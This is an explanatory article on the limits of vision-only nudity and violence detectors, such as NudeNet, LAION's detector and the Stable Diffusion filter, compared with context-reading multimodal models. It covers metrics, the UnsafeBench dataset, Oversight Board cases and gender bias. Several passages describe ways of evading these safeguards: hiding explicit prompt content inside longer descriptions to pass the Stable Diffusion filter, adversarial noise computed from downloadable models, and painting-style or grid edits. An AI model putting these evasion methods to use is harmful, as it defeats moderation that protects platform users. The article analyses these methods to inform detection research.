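# Limits of vision-only detectors in finding sexual and violent content, compared with multimodal models that read context

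## What automatic detection of sexual and violent images involves

Automatic detection of sexual and violent images uses software to decide whether a picture breaks a rule about sex or violence. The software labels a picture "flag" if it seems to break the rule and "pass" otherwise. Social media platforms run this software on what people post, and developers of image generators run it on what their models produce. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, has a built-in filter that blocks explicit pictures before the user sees them. LAION, an organisation that publishes huge image collections for training AI, uses such software to report unsafe pictures in its own data, as Qu, Shen and colleagues describe in *UnsafeBench* (2024).

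Whether an image should be flagged depends on a policy, the written rules on what to flag and which exceptions apply. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in that of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Those counts cover every kind of content, not just sex and violence. Policies also have more than two outcomes. Under its *Adult nudity and sexual activity* rules, Meta normally removes a photograph of visible genitals, can leave up a similar photograph in a medical context behind a warning label, and shows near-nudity only to adults. Most published tests reduce these outcomes to flag or pass.

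Two kinds of system detect sexual and violent images automatically. A vision-only detector uses only the image's pixels. It may be an object detector, which draws boxes around listed things such as exposed body parts or weapons and gives each box a confidence score, or a whole-image classifier, which gives the entire image one score or label. NudeNet, a popular open-source nudity tool, includes both. A multimodal model takes an image and text together and answers in text. One trained specifically to judge whether content breaks a safety policy is called a guard model. As a last step, both kinds of system use a decision rule to turn the boxes, scores or words into "flag" or "pass". Often the rule flags any image that scores above a set threshold.

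### Five kinds of context

Even a very good object detector often can't determine whether an image is harmful, because harm can also depend on context. Context here means anything other than the presence of a listed object that determines whether an image is harmful. It comes in five kinds that are easy to confuse.

Whether an image is sexual or violent depends partly on what the people in it are doing and how the people and objects relate to each other. Two men punching each other, one of them bleeding, could be boxing in a ring with a referee or brawling outside a bar. A list of the people, fists and blood would be much the same for both scenes, but YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* ban beatings and brawls only outside professional or professionally supervised sporting events. For sexual content, Meta's rules cover "implicit" sexual activity, in which the genitals or the contact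 are out of sight but the position of the bodies shows what is happening. The rules also define squeezing a breast by curved fingers together with marks and a clear change of shape, but allow it in breastfeeding.

Text inside an image can also make it harmful. A photograph of a front door is harmless until someone writes "I know what time you get home" across it, and a detector that cannot read text will miss the threat. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a child-safety filter whose annotators found 44 images in a test set of 1,054 where embedded text carried all or nearly all of the safety-relevant signal. They judged 25 of those 44 unsafe. This is a small share of one test set, and the share could easily be larger on a platform full of memes or screenshots.

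An image's context includes its caption or title, the conversation it belongs to and, in video, the neighbouring frames. A still of a raised hand could show the moment before a slap or a high five. YouTube gives the example of surgery footage with open wounds, which is more likely to get an exception if the uploader explains what the operation is and why it is taking place than if the title promises to gross viewers out.

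The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered two harder cases in *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety*, published in August 2026. Both involved videos that women filmed on buses. In one, from India, a man tries to grope the woman filming. In the other, from Brazil, a man holds his clothed genitals. Meta removed both under its rules on sexual exploitation. The Board found that neither broke the rules, because the captions made clear that the posts were raising awareness of harassment, as did text over the Brazilian footage. Several human reviewers had assessed both posts before Meta removed them, so having the caption available was evidently not enough. In the Brazilian case, Meta's internal guidance encouraged reviewers to remove even posts that condemned the behaviour.

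An image alone cannot establish consent, age, identity or purpose. If a woman sends her boyfriend an intimate photograph and he posts it after they split up, the posting is abuse even though the file is unchanged. The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision, *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, centred on this problem. Someone had posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A user told the Board that it impersonated a friend without her consent. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was a real person, because she had not reported the video herself. To establish lack of consent, the company relies on signals from outside the image, such as a report from the person depicted, a vengeful caption, or word from the police, the media or survivors' representatives. Age is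 only slightly easier to judge, because software can estimate how old someone looks but not confirm how old they are. Given this uncertainty, Meta's nudity policy removes sexual imagery by default to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage content.

The last kind of context is the policy in force. A photograph of a bare chest in a lesson on breast cancer may be fine on a medical site and forbidden in an app for small children. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe acceptability as a relation between an image and the policy currently applied to it, rather than a property of the image alone. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) illustrates this with 62 pairs of images, each labelled under five policies. The loosest policy treats all human expression as safe, while the strictest may treat even innocuous physical contact as unsafe.

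Relations, actions and embedded words are all in the pixels, so a system with the right training and some means of reading text could in principle recover them. Captions, threads and earlier frames are available only if the operator supplies them, and operators often don't. Researchers also leave out context. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models the text and images of each post but not the conversation around it, which they list among the study's limitations. An operator can also write a policy into a multimodal model's instructions, while a vision-only detector already has one built in through its training labels, list of objects and threshold. Neither people nor models can reliably determine consent, true age, identity or purpose from the image alone, though a caption or a victim's report may provide this information.

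Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tried to mark out where the evidence runs short. They assembled 2,166 image-text cases on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, and had experts label whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision under the policy. Where it was not, the missing piece was the audience (general, or children) or the purpose (medical, educational, public safety, or none). They then broke the cases down by whether the text alone, the image alone, or the two together would settle the matter:

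- In 38.9% of cases any of the three was enough.
- In 21.8% none was, so even a perfect reader of both image and text should have held off.
- In 17.4% the image alone looked sufficient, until the accompanying text reopened the question.
- In 2.5% neither was enough alone but the pair was.

Lu and colleagues included undecidable cases on purpose, so these shares are weak evidence of how often such cases occur on a real platform. The 17.4% is still a problem for any vision-only detector, because nothing in the pixels indicates that the classification is uncertain.

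### Counting right and wrong flags

Researchers score a detector by comparing its answers with labels that people have given the same images. For example, a hypothetical detector might check 1,000 images, 30 of which are unsafe, and flag 60.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 20 (true flags) | 40 (false flags) |
| Detector passes | 10 (misses) | 930 (correct passes) |

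Suppose a detector checks 1,000 images. It flags 20 unsafe images and misses 10, and it wrongly flags 40 safe images and passes the other 930. Prevalence is the share of all images that are unsafe, which is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, which is 20 out of 60, or 0.33. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the detector flags, which is 20 out of 30, or 0.67. The false-positive rate is the share of safe images that it flags, which is 40 out of 970, or about 4%. Accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly, which is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%.

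Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures but the least useful here. A program that passed every image would get 970 right and score 97%, higher than the detector, without catching any unsafe images. Google's machine learning course advises against using accuracy on imbalanced data, where one class greatly outnumbers the other. It recommends recall when misses are worse than false alarms. Improving either precision or recall usually worsens the other. Lowering the threshold, for example, helps the detector catch more unsafe images but also makes it flag more safe ones.

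F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.44 for the detector in the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. Majumdar and colleagues took a random sample of Bluesky posts and labelled 2.7% of them unsafe under at least one of the platform's rules. On that sample, Bluesky's own moderation system, which combines automatic tools with human moderators, had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. Every post it flagged was unsafe, but it missed nearly nine in ten unsafe posts. The ordinary average of the two figures would be 0.56, whereas the F1 was 0.22.

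F1 also has a weakness, because it changes with prevalence. If the imaginary detector is run on a new set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe images, and still catches two thirds of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags about 4% of the safe ones, it makes about 333 true flags and 21 false ones. Precision rises from 0.33 to 0.94 and F1 from 0.44 to 0.78, though the detector has not changed. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test set was unsafe.

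### The UnsafeBench images

Much of the evidence on how vision-only detectors compare with multimodal models comes from one such set, UnsafeBench. Qu and colleagues built it because they found no labelled collection that covered the whole range of unsafe images. They defined "unsafe" using OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. The policy's 11 categories are sexual content, violence, hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking images, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The policy is cautious. It places a ballot box under "political" and the prevention of disease under "health", so a score across all 11 categories covers much that few people would call harmful.

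The team broke the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model, Vicuna-33b, suggest ten more examples for each category, which gave 158 unsafe keywords. They used these to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from web pages, for real-world images, and Lexica, a public gallery, for AI-generated ones. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 candidates.

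Three of the authors labelled the images. Two of them independently marked each image safe, unsafe or, if it was too blurry or garbled to judge, not applicable. Where they disagreed, the third also labelled the image, and the majority label was used. In a second round, they sorted the unsafe images into categories, choosing the predominant one where several fitted. They dropped 2,786 images as not applicable, mostly from Lexica, and kept 10,146.

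| Category | LAION-5B safe | LAION-5B unsafe | Lexica safe | Lexica unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 158 | 352 | 213 | 331 | 1,054 |
| Violence | 268 | 174 | 286 | 232 | 960 |
| All 11 categories | 3,228 | 1,832 | 2,870 | 2,216 | 10,146 |

Across the whole set, 40% of images are unsafe, about fifteen times the share Majumdar and colleagues found in random Bluesky posts. In the sexual category, the share is 65%. A program that flagged all 1,054 images in that category, without any ability to tell safe from unsafe, would have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.79. In the violence category, where 42% of images are unsafe, flagging every image would give an F1 of only 0.59. These two F1 scores are the baselines for judging a detector's F1 in each category.

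The safe images came up in searches for unsafe keywords, so many of them probably resemble unsafe images, which makes the set a harder test of whether a detector wrongly flags safe images than a random sample of harmless pictures would be. The violence category is narrower than its name suggests, because gore, mutilation and disturbing injuries appear under "shocking".

The labels are somewhat unreliable. Qu and colleagues describe agreement between annotators as moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They also acknowledge that three annotators is few and that most of the Lexica images come from one generator, Stable Diffusion. Those images date from 2024 or earlier, and newer generators may produce images that cause detectors to fail in other ways.

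UnsafeBench tests only part of a model's ability to use context. Each item is a single image with one label under one policy. A detector can do badly by misreading an action or failing to read words in the image, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a multimodal model can use a caption or conversation, or adapt to a change of policy.

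## How vision-only detectors reach a decision

A vision-only detector's decision rule can use only the information that earlier steps have kept. Those steps discard most of the context in an image, some of it before the software checks for unsafe content.

### One photograph through an object detector

Researchers often use *NudeNet*, a package developed by notAI-tech, to detect nudity. Its default model takes images of 320 by 320 pixels. notAI-tech trained the model from YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a popular, fast object detector. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once", because the network processes the whole image in a single pass.

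First the program shrinks the photograph to fit the 320-pixel square. A picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels loses more than 99% of its pixels, and a detail 100 pixels across ends up 8 pixels wide. Small print on a poster or a face in the background can vanish here. (notAI-tech also offers a larger model that works at 640 by 640.)

Next the network proposes boxes. *Comparative Analysis of YOLO Architectures for Human Body Part Detection* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original YOLO method divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts boxes for objects whose centres lie inside it. YOLOv8 uses three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, and predicts one box per cell. A 320 × 320-pixel image therefore produces 40 × 40 + 20 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 2,100 candidate boxes, most of which contain nothing of interest.

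The network gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 for each class on its list, and the program keeps the class with the highest score. NudeNet has 18 classes. At this step, the program drops anything without a class, such as a hand round someone's throat, however clearly it shows in the picture.

Several candidates usually land on the same object, so the program deletes the duplicates, a step that engineers call non-maximum suppression. It measures how closely two boxes coincide by their intersection over union, or IoU:

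IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

notAI-tech's sample output includes a box 24 pixels wide and 38 high around an exposed breast. Suppose the network had also proposed the same box four pixels to the right. The two would share 760 square pixels out of 1,064, an IoU of 0.71. When the IoU exceeds a set limit, the program keeps the box with the higher score and deletes the other. A sample program from OpenCV, a computer vision library, sets the limit at 0.4. Real objects can get lost here too. If two bodies are pressed together, the boxes around the same part of each may overlap so much that the program deletes one.

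The threshold then removes weak detections. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an older NudeNet detector to check pictures from image generators and kept only boxes that scored at least 0.6, so a box at 0.59 was treated the same as no detection.

In the last step, a rule turns the detections into a decision. Xue and colleagues ignored the positions of the boxes and flagged an image if any detected class name was on their list of unsafe classes. A script on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, gives one such list: exposed female or male breasts, female or male genitalia, buttocks and anus, each with a threshold of 0.2. The script's author disabled the classes for feet, bellies and armpits but kept the one for bare male chests, so the script can flag a photo of a man at a swimming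 pool.

notAI-tech's sample output contains six boxes: a belly (0.85), a female face (0.80), two exposed breasts (0.80 and 0.77), an armpit (0.70) and exposed female genitalia (0.68). The script's rule would flag this image because of the breasts and genitalia. It makes no use of the face, of where anything is, or of how many people are in the picture. In effect the image takes the score of its most confident listed box, and the rule then cuts even that number down to a yes or no.

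### NudeNet's classes and history

Nine of NudeNet's 18 classes are for exposed body parts: female and male breasts, female and male genitalia, buttocks, anus, belly, feet and armpits. Seven more are for covered parts, and the last two are for female and male faces. NudeNet has no class for covered male genitals, so it cannot label what the man in the Brazilian bus video was holding. It also has no classes for acts or age.

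The package has changed considerably between versions. Version 1, still available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, had a box detector with six classes, all exposed body parts. People in an online community had labelled its 12,000 training images. For version 2, notAI-tech expanded the default list to 16 classes and trained the detector on 160,000 images labelled by software, partly from heat maps showing which areas had influenced a classifier. The detector had far more examples to learn from, but it could also learn the labelling software's mistakes. Version 2's documentation describes a covered breast as "provocative, but covered", so a label that looks purely anatomical includes a judgement about the picture. Version 3 followed in September 2023, and release 3.4.2 came out in July 2024, according to the release list on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages. Old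 versions stay in use for years; Xue and colleagues, for example, loaded version 2's "base" detector, which has only six classes.

Versions 1 and 2 of NudeNet also included a classifier that gives the whole image one probability of being safe and one of being unsafe, with no boxes for a moderator to inspect. The documentation for the current package covers only the box detector, but the old classifier is still available as a separate package on PyPI. Qu and colleagues used this classifier when they tested "NudeNet" on UnsafeBench, whereas Xue and colleagues used the box detector, so results reported for "NudeNet" can come from different programs. Qu and colleagues also say the classifier was trained on the 160,000 automatically labelled images, while notAI-tech gives that number for the detector.

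An object detector can be trained to find sex acts as well as body parts. Barletta and colleagues trained theirs on ten classes. Five were body parts (anus, breast, buttocks, penis and vagina), and the others were oral sex, penetration, "penetration position", masturbation and "porn". Detecting sex acts as if they were objects recovers some of the context that NudeNet loses, but only for acts that someone has listed and labelled.

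### Weapon detectors

A weapon detector goes through the same steps with a different list of objects, typically guns and knives. The simplest decision rule is to flag every image in which the detector finds one.

Flagging an image because it contains a particular object works fairly well for nudity, because many policies restrict the visible body part itself. Policies on violence mostly concern acts and injuries, so a rule that flags weapons has to assume that pictures of weapons generally show people using them on each other. The detector's bounding box gives the weapon's class, position and confidence score. It doesn't record who is holding the weapon, where it is pointing, whether it is a toy, or whether the person in front of it is being threatened or is a customer in a shop. A rule that flags any weapon therefore flags a chef holding a knife as well as an attacker, and it misses a fist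 fight because there is no weapon to detect.

A weapon detector's usefulness depends on where the images come from. At a school entrance, a gun breaks the rules whatever its owner intends, so detecting the gun is enough. The detector is much less useful on a social network, where hunters, cooks, museum visitors and film fans may post pictures of guns and knives for harmless reasons.

Test sets can hide a detector's failure to distinguish violence from weapon possession. Qu and colleagues used an outside collection of 132 "violent behavior" images from a weapon-detection project on Roboflow, a site that hosts image datasets. They describe the contents as the use of guns, knife-holding and wall-jumping. A program that flagged every weapon could score well on a set like this without making that distinction, though it might miss the wall-jumping images. By contrast, *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and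 colleagues, 2025) uses separate categories for violence and weapons in its training data, but groups weapons with substance abuse.

### What mean average precision measures

Researchers usually score object detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which measures the accuracy of predicted boxes rather than of decisions about whole images. People first draw a box around every object from the detector's list of classes in a set of test images. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a human-drawn box enough, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. A second prediction for the same object counts as wrong.

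For each class, the researchers sort the predictions from most to least confident and work down the list, calculating precision and recall after each one. Here both measures count boxes. Plotting precision p against recall r gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP) for that class:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision (AP) values across all classes. Suppose the test images contain three knives, and the detector makes four knife predictions that are, in order of confidence, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision, the share of predictions so far that are right, is 1 when the detector finds the first knife and 2/3 when it finds the second. The third knife counts as 0 because the detector misses it. The AP for knives is then (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56.

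Barletta and colleagues used 5,090 images with 8,247 boxes, and their best model, YOLO11m, reached an mAP of 0.438. On a stricter version of the measure, which averages results across IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, the score fell to 0.243. The model often found roughly the right region but drew the box inaccurately. That would be a serious fault in software that blurs body parts, but it would do little harm to a rule that flags an image when any listed class is detected, because the rule uses only the class name. A detector with a mediocre mAP can therefore make better decisions about whole images than its score suggests.

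A high mAP can also overstate how well a detector works. It is an average over classes, so good results on common or harmless body parts can hide poor results on the one that matters. If a detector with 18 classes had an AP of 0.95 on 17 of them and 0.30 on exposed male genitalia, its mAP would still be 0.91. The average also covers the whole range of confidence scores, while an operator has to use a single threshold.

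False alarms can add up because the decision rule flags an image when any listed class is detected. Suppose each of six listed classes produces a false box on 1% of harmless images, and these errors occur independently. The rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, of harmless images, though each class looks reliable alone. The mAP barely reflects this problem if nearly all the test images contain nudity.

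More fundamentally, the human-drawn boxes record whether an image contains a breast or a knife, not whether it breaks a policy. A detector with a perfect mAP of 1.0 would draw an accurate box around the breast of a breastfeeding mother, and the usual rule would still flag the image.

### Whole-image classifiers built on CLIP

Many whole-image classifiers rely on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on more than 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. In training, OpenAI gave it batches of images and texts and adjusted both encoders to predict which belonged together. A photograph of a dog on a beach thus ends up with a vector close to that of the words "a dog on a beach". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

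cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v is the image's vector and t is the text's. The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0), the similarity is 3 / (5 × 1), or 0.6. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

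Several of these classifiers use a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, which shrinks an image to 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 colour values) and converts it into 768 numbers. The captions CLIP was trained on often mention actions and settings as well as objects, so the 768 numbers can include information that NudeNet's labels leave out. But they have no separate entries for each person or object, or for who is doing what to whom, so a classifier has to rely on whatever information about these remains.

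Classifiers built on CLIP are vision-only because they receive only pixels in use, even though CLIP itself was trained on text as well as images. Some compare the image with text vectors, but the developers calculated those vectors in advance and use the same ones for every image. A caption posted with a photograph therefore has no effect on the result.

**LAION's NSFW detector** ("not safe for work") is a small neural network that takes CLIP's image vector as input. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the team collected training images by searching an earlier LAION collection for pictures whose CLIP vectors lay close to keywords for five categories: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (sexual anime) and sexy. CLIP therefore helped choose the training examples and also supplied the features, so a wrong association in CLIP could enter the detector in two ways. The output is a single score from 0 (safe)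 to 1 (unsafe), which doesn't show why an image is in doubt. A swimwear advertisement and a blurry explicit photograph could both get 0.6. LAION reported an accuracy of 96.1% on 3,000 hand-labelled images, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), and NVIDIA still offers the detector for filtering image datasets, according to its *NSFW Classifier* documentation.

**The Stable Diffusion filter** compares each generated picture with a fixed list of concepts. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) sets out the steps. The filter calculates the picture's CLIP vector v and its cosine similarity to 17 concept vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which has its own threshold τ. It blocks the picture if

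cos(v, cᵢ) > τᵢ for any i from 1 to 17

A few other vectors represent "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds and so blocks more. Qu and colleagues count 20 concepts in total, apparently including these, and give "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples. *DiffGuard* (2024) points out that the developers released the concepts only as vectors, without the words behind them. People who install the filter therefore can't read which concepts it checks for.

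The filter ignores subject matter that is far from every concept on the list. It also ignores the user's prompt, even though the generator has just used that prompt to make the picture. Because a single vector represents the entire picture, extra scenery can move the vector away from a forbidden concept. *DiffGuard* describes how users exploit this by placing the explicit part of a prompt inside a longer description.

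**Q16** replaces hand-written concepts with learned ones. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) named it after a question that dataset creators should answer about whether their data could be offensive, insulting or threatening, or cause anxiety. They converted two sentences into CLIP vectors, one describing an image as being about something positive and the other about something negative. Then they adjusted the vectors, without changing CLIP itself, until the vectors best separated "good" from "bad" images in a collection that 2,716 people had rated for morality. The adjusted vectors no longer correspond to any sentence a person could read. Q16 classifies a new image by which of the two vectors it is more similar to.

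This works with little data. Sixty training images brought accuracy above 90%, and the full training set brought it to 96.3%. A conventional image network, ResNet50, reached at most 85.0% after the team fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the same images. A ResNet50 from CLIP with learned prompts reached 90.6%. CLIP's training on captions probably accounts for some of that gain, though CLIP was also trained on far more images.

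The 96.3% applies only to fairly clear cases. People had rated the images on a scale, and Schramowski and colleagues labeled the 962 with an average below 2.5 as bad and the 712 above 3.5 as good. They left out the other 1,267 (43% of the collection), whose average ratings fell in between. Q16 was therefore not trained on borderline images or given any in that test, but it still has to classify every new image as good or bad.

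Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, and it picked out 40,501 images. The most frequent labels among them were gas mask, guillotine and revolver, with 725 images labelled revolver. So a whole-image classifier can equate an object with an act, as a weapon detector does, even without a weapon class. Q16 also found scenes that a list of objects would miss, including a person murdered with a screwdriver, which ImageNet had labelled "screwdriver". Schramowski and colleagues meant people to check these results and advised against using them to remove specific images. Later researchers have used Q16 to judge images automatically. Xue and colleagues counted a generated image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, which catches more unsafe images but keeps the false alarms of both.

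### Several scores, or a network trained for the task

Some whole-image classifiers give separate scores for different kinds of content. MultiHeaded, which Qu and colleagues also tested, has five small classifiers on top of CLIP, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its developers trained it on only 800 AI-generated pictures. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar system that covers three themes and flags an image that falls under any of them. This is NudeNet's rule, applied to the whole image instead of to boxes. Among commercial products, Hive's *Visual Moderation* scores nudity and sexual activity separately. Hive warns customers that a score of 0.99 for "no sexual activity" doesn't make an image clean, because the same image can score highly for nudity or a sex toy.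 Separate scores let an operator treat a nude portrait differently from a sex act, but only if the developer put them in different categories.

Developers can also fine-tune a whole vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and relates every patch to every other before it produces a label. A hand in one corner can therefore affect how the network processes a face in another. Fine-tuning can change how the network relates patches, whereas the CLIP-based classifiers above leave the image encoder unchanged. Xu and colleagues used a fine-tuned SigLIP model for the first pass of their search for harmful pictures in a LAION collection. A fine-tuned transformer still produces a label from a fixed list, with no record of which patches mattered or why.

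A convolutional network, an older design that recognizes images by combining local patterns, can outperform a transformer. In *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, Akyon and Temizel (2023) compared a transformer with several convolutional networks. On LSPD, a pornography dataset, the transformer's F1 score was 0.920, against 0.952 for the best convolutional network. Akyon and Temizel trained each model for only six passes through the data and attributed the transformer's lower score to its slow learning, so this is weak evidence against transformers in general.

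Their results also show how much a detector's decisions depend on its training labels. LSPD's "sexy" category includes explicit nudity along with bikinis, lingerie and cleavage, while the "sexy" category in NudeNet's dataset excludes explicit nudity. LAION's detector, which they hadn't trained on either dataset, got an F1 of 0.623 for "sexy" images on LSPD and 0.855 on NudeNet's. The two datasets also contain different pictures, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap. But a network trained on LSPD would learn to put a topless photograph and a bikini advertisement in the same class. An operator who wanted to allow only the advertisement couldn't separate them by adjusting the threshold for that class.

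## What vision-only detectors miss and what they flag wrongly

When a detector puts a topless photograph and a bikini advertisement in the same class, the mistake comes from how people labelled its training images. Other mistakes arise when the program shrinks the image, matches it against a fixed list, or uses a decision rule that discards everything except one score. A detector can also be wrong when every step works, because the image lacks the information needed to classify it correctly. Engineers can fix a list or a training set, but more training can't supply that missing information.

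### Unsafe images that pass

Suppose a photograph shows two clothed people in a sexual position. NudeNet might correctly detect two faces, a covered breast and covered buttocks. None of these is on the usual list of unsafe classes, and NudeNet has no class for what the two people are doing, so the image passes. An operator could add the covered classes to the unsafe list, but the filter would then flag a large share of ordinary photographs of women.

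Whole-image classifiers can respond to a pose or a setting, but their miss rates vary widely. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three of them on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. NudeNet's old classifier missed 4%, OpenNSFW2 (a model from Yahoo) missed 5%, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, missed 28%. The team also tested their own CLIP-based method. None of the images it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and flattering light.

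Written threats and offers of sex get through because the detector can't read text. A clothed selfie with a price and a phone number across it contains no listed body part, and the number may have become illegible when the image was shrunk. Harm can also come from combining a picture with separate text. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, collected 2,100 pairs in which the image and the text each look harmless alone. For instance, a picture of a shadowy figure suggests stalking when paired with words about following someone. For most of the pairs, the team had GPT-4o, a multimodal model, split a harmful scenario into a safe picture and a safe sentence, and people then checked the result. Only 36 pairs involve violence or threats, and 41 involve harassment or sexual suggestion. Because every image had to be harmless by itself, a vision-only detector that works as intended will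 pass all 2,100.

Many detectors can't find violence. Of the five vision-only classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested on UnsafeBench, only Q16 and MultiHeaded cover it. NudeNet, LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion filter have no class or concept for violence, so they will normally pass a photograph of a man kicking someone on the ground. A weapon detector also passes it, because the photograph shows no weapon. A developer could add a class for blood, but it would also flag nosebleeds, operations and horror films.

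Detectors can also miss sexual and violent content in drawn and painted images. Qu and colleagues grouped the errors on UnsafeBench by image similarity. Among the AI-generated sexual images that NudeNet, LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion filter missed, two of the four groups showed nudity in an artistic style. The classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity in real-world images. Artistic fight scenes were also common among the violent images missed by Q16 and by GPT-4V, an early multimodal model, so this weakness isn't confined to vision-only detectors. Images made up of a grid of four or nine smaller ones were also often missed.

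To test whether style and layout caused the errors, the team took 40 realistic unsafe photographs, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the classifiers had already got right. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, from 0.1 to 0.6, and also rebuilt each as a 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grid, which gave 360 variations. A manual check found that many of the redrawn pictures no longer showed the same thing, leaving only 17 originals and their 153 variations. The team tested NudeNet and LAION's detector on the sexual images and Q16 on the violent ones. Correct predictions generally fell as the painting effect got stronger and the grid got finer.

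This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is very small. Each figure is based on at most 17 original images, so one changed answer moves a classifier's score by about six percentage points or more. The team had also picked images the classifiers got right, so the scores started out perfect and edits could only lower them. The steady decline as the edits got stronger is therefore more convincing than the decline itself.

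The two edits probably work in different ways. Qu and colleagues attribute the painting effect to training data, since all three classifiers learned from real-world images. Grids may cause errors earlier, when the image is resized. A CLIP-based classifier that shrinks its input to 224 pixels across leaves each picture in a four-by-four grid only 56 pixels wide, with little detail for recognising an assault.

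People can also cause misses on purpose. Qu and colleagues added faint noise to images that each classifier had labeled correctly. Random noise had almost no effect. But when they used the classifier's internals to calculate the noise that would cause the most errors, their strongest attack left each of the five vision-only classifiers correct on at most 0.3% of those images. This requires a copy of the model, and anyone can download these five.

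### Harmless images that get flagged

Most policies make exceptions for things like medicine, breastfeeding, art and news, but the usual decision rule does not include them. As a result, even when a detector draws a correct box, it leads to a wrong flag on a breastfeeding mother, a mastectomy scar or a sword in a museum case. Combat sport and war photography are harder for whole-image classifiers, because a boxing match looks like a fight and a news photograph of a wounded civilian does show an injury.

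One such removal reached the Oversight Board. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, each with a description, and five of them showed uncovered female nipples. An automated system removed the post without human involvement, although the nudity policy specifically allowed nipples for "breast cancer awareness". The system failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared on the picture in Portuguese. The company admitted the error and restored the post once the Board took up the case.

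The Board told the company, now called Meta, to get better at detecting text laid over images. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, an improved system went live on Instagram in July 2021. During 30 days in early 2023, it helped send 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed to human reviewers for a final decision. Wrongful removals of this kind had probably been routine before then, because the older system couldn't detect reasons to doubt that a post should be removed.

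The Board added that inaccurate automation would hit women hardest, because the rules treat male and female nipples differently. Detectors also flag women more often than men when no nipples are visible. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three whole-image classifiers: LAION's detector, the Stable Diffusion filter, and a convolutional network they call NSFW-CNN. They ran the classifiers on two sets of photographs they assumed were safe, one from Google Conceptual Captions, a loosely filtered collection of web images, and one from MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection widely used in research. The table gives the share of each set that each classifier flagged.

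| Classifier | Google, women | Google, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's detector flagged nearly one in five of the women in the Google set, against one in 150 of the men. Revealing pictures can't fully explain this gap, because most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera, and the gap on MSCOCO was still more than sixfold. Some of the flagged pictures may have been revealing enough for a strict policy to forbid, and Leu and colleagues acknowledge that the Google set could contain more borderline material. The Stable Diffusion filter showed almost no gender difference on MSCOCO, so a large gap isn't inevitable in a classifier built on CLIP.

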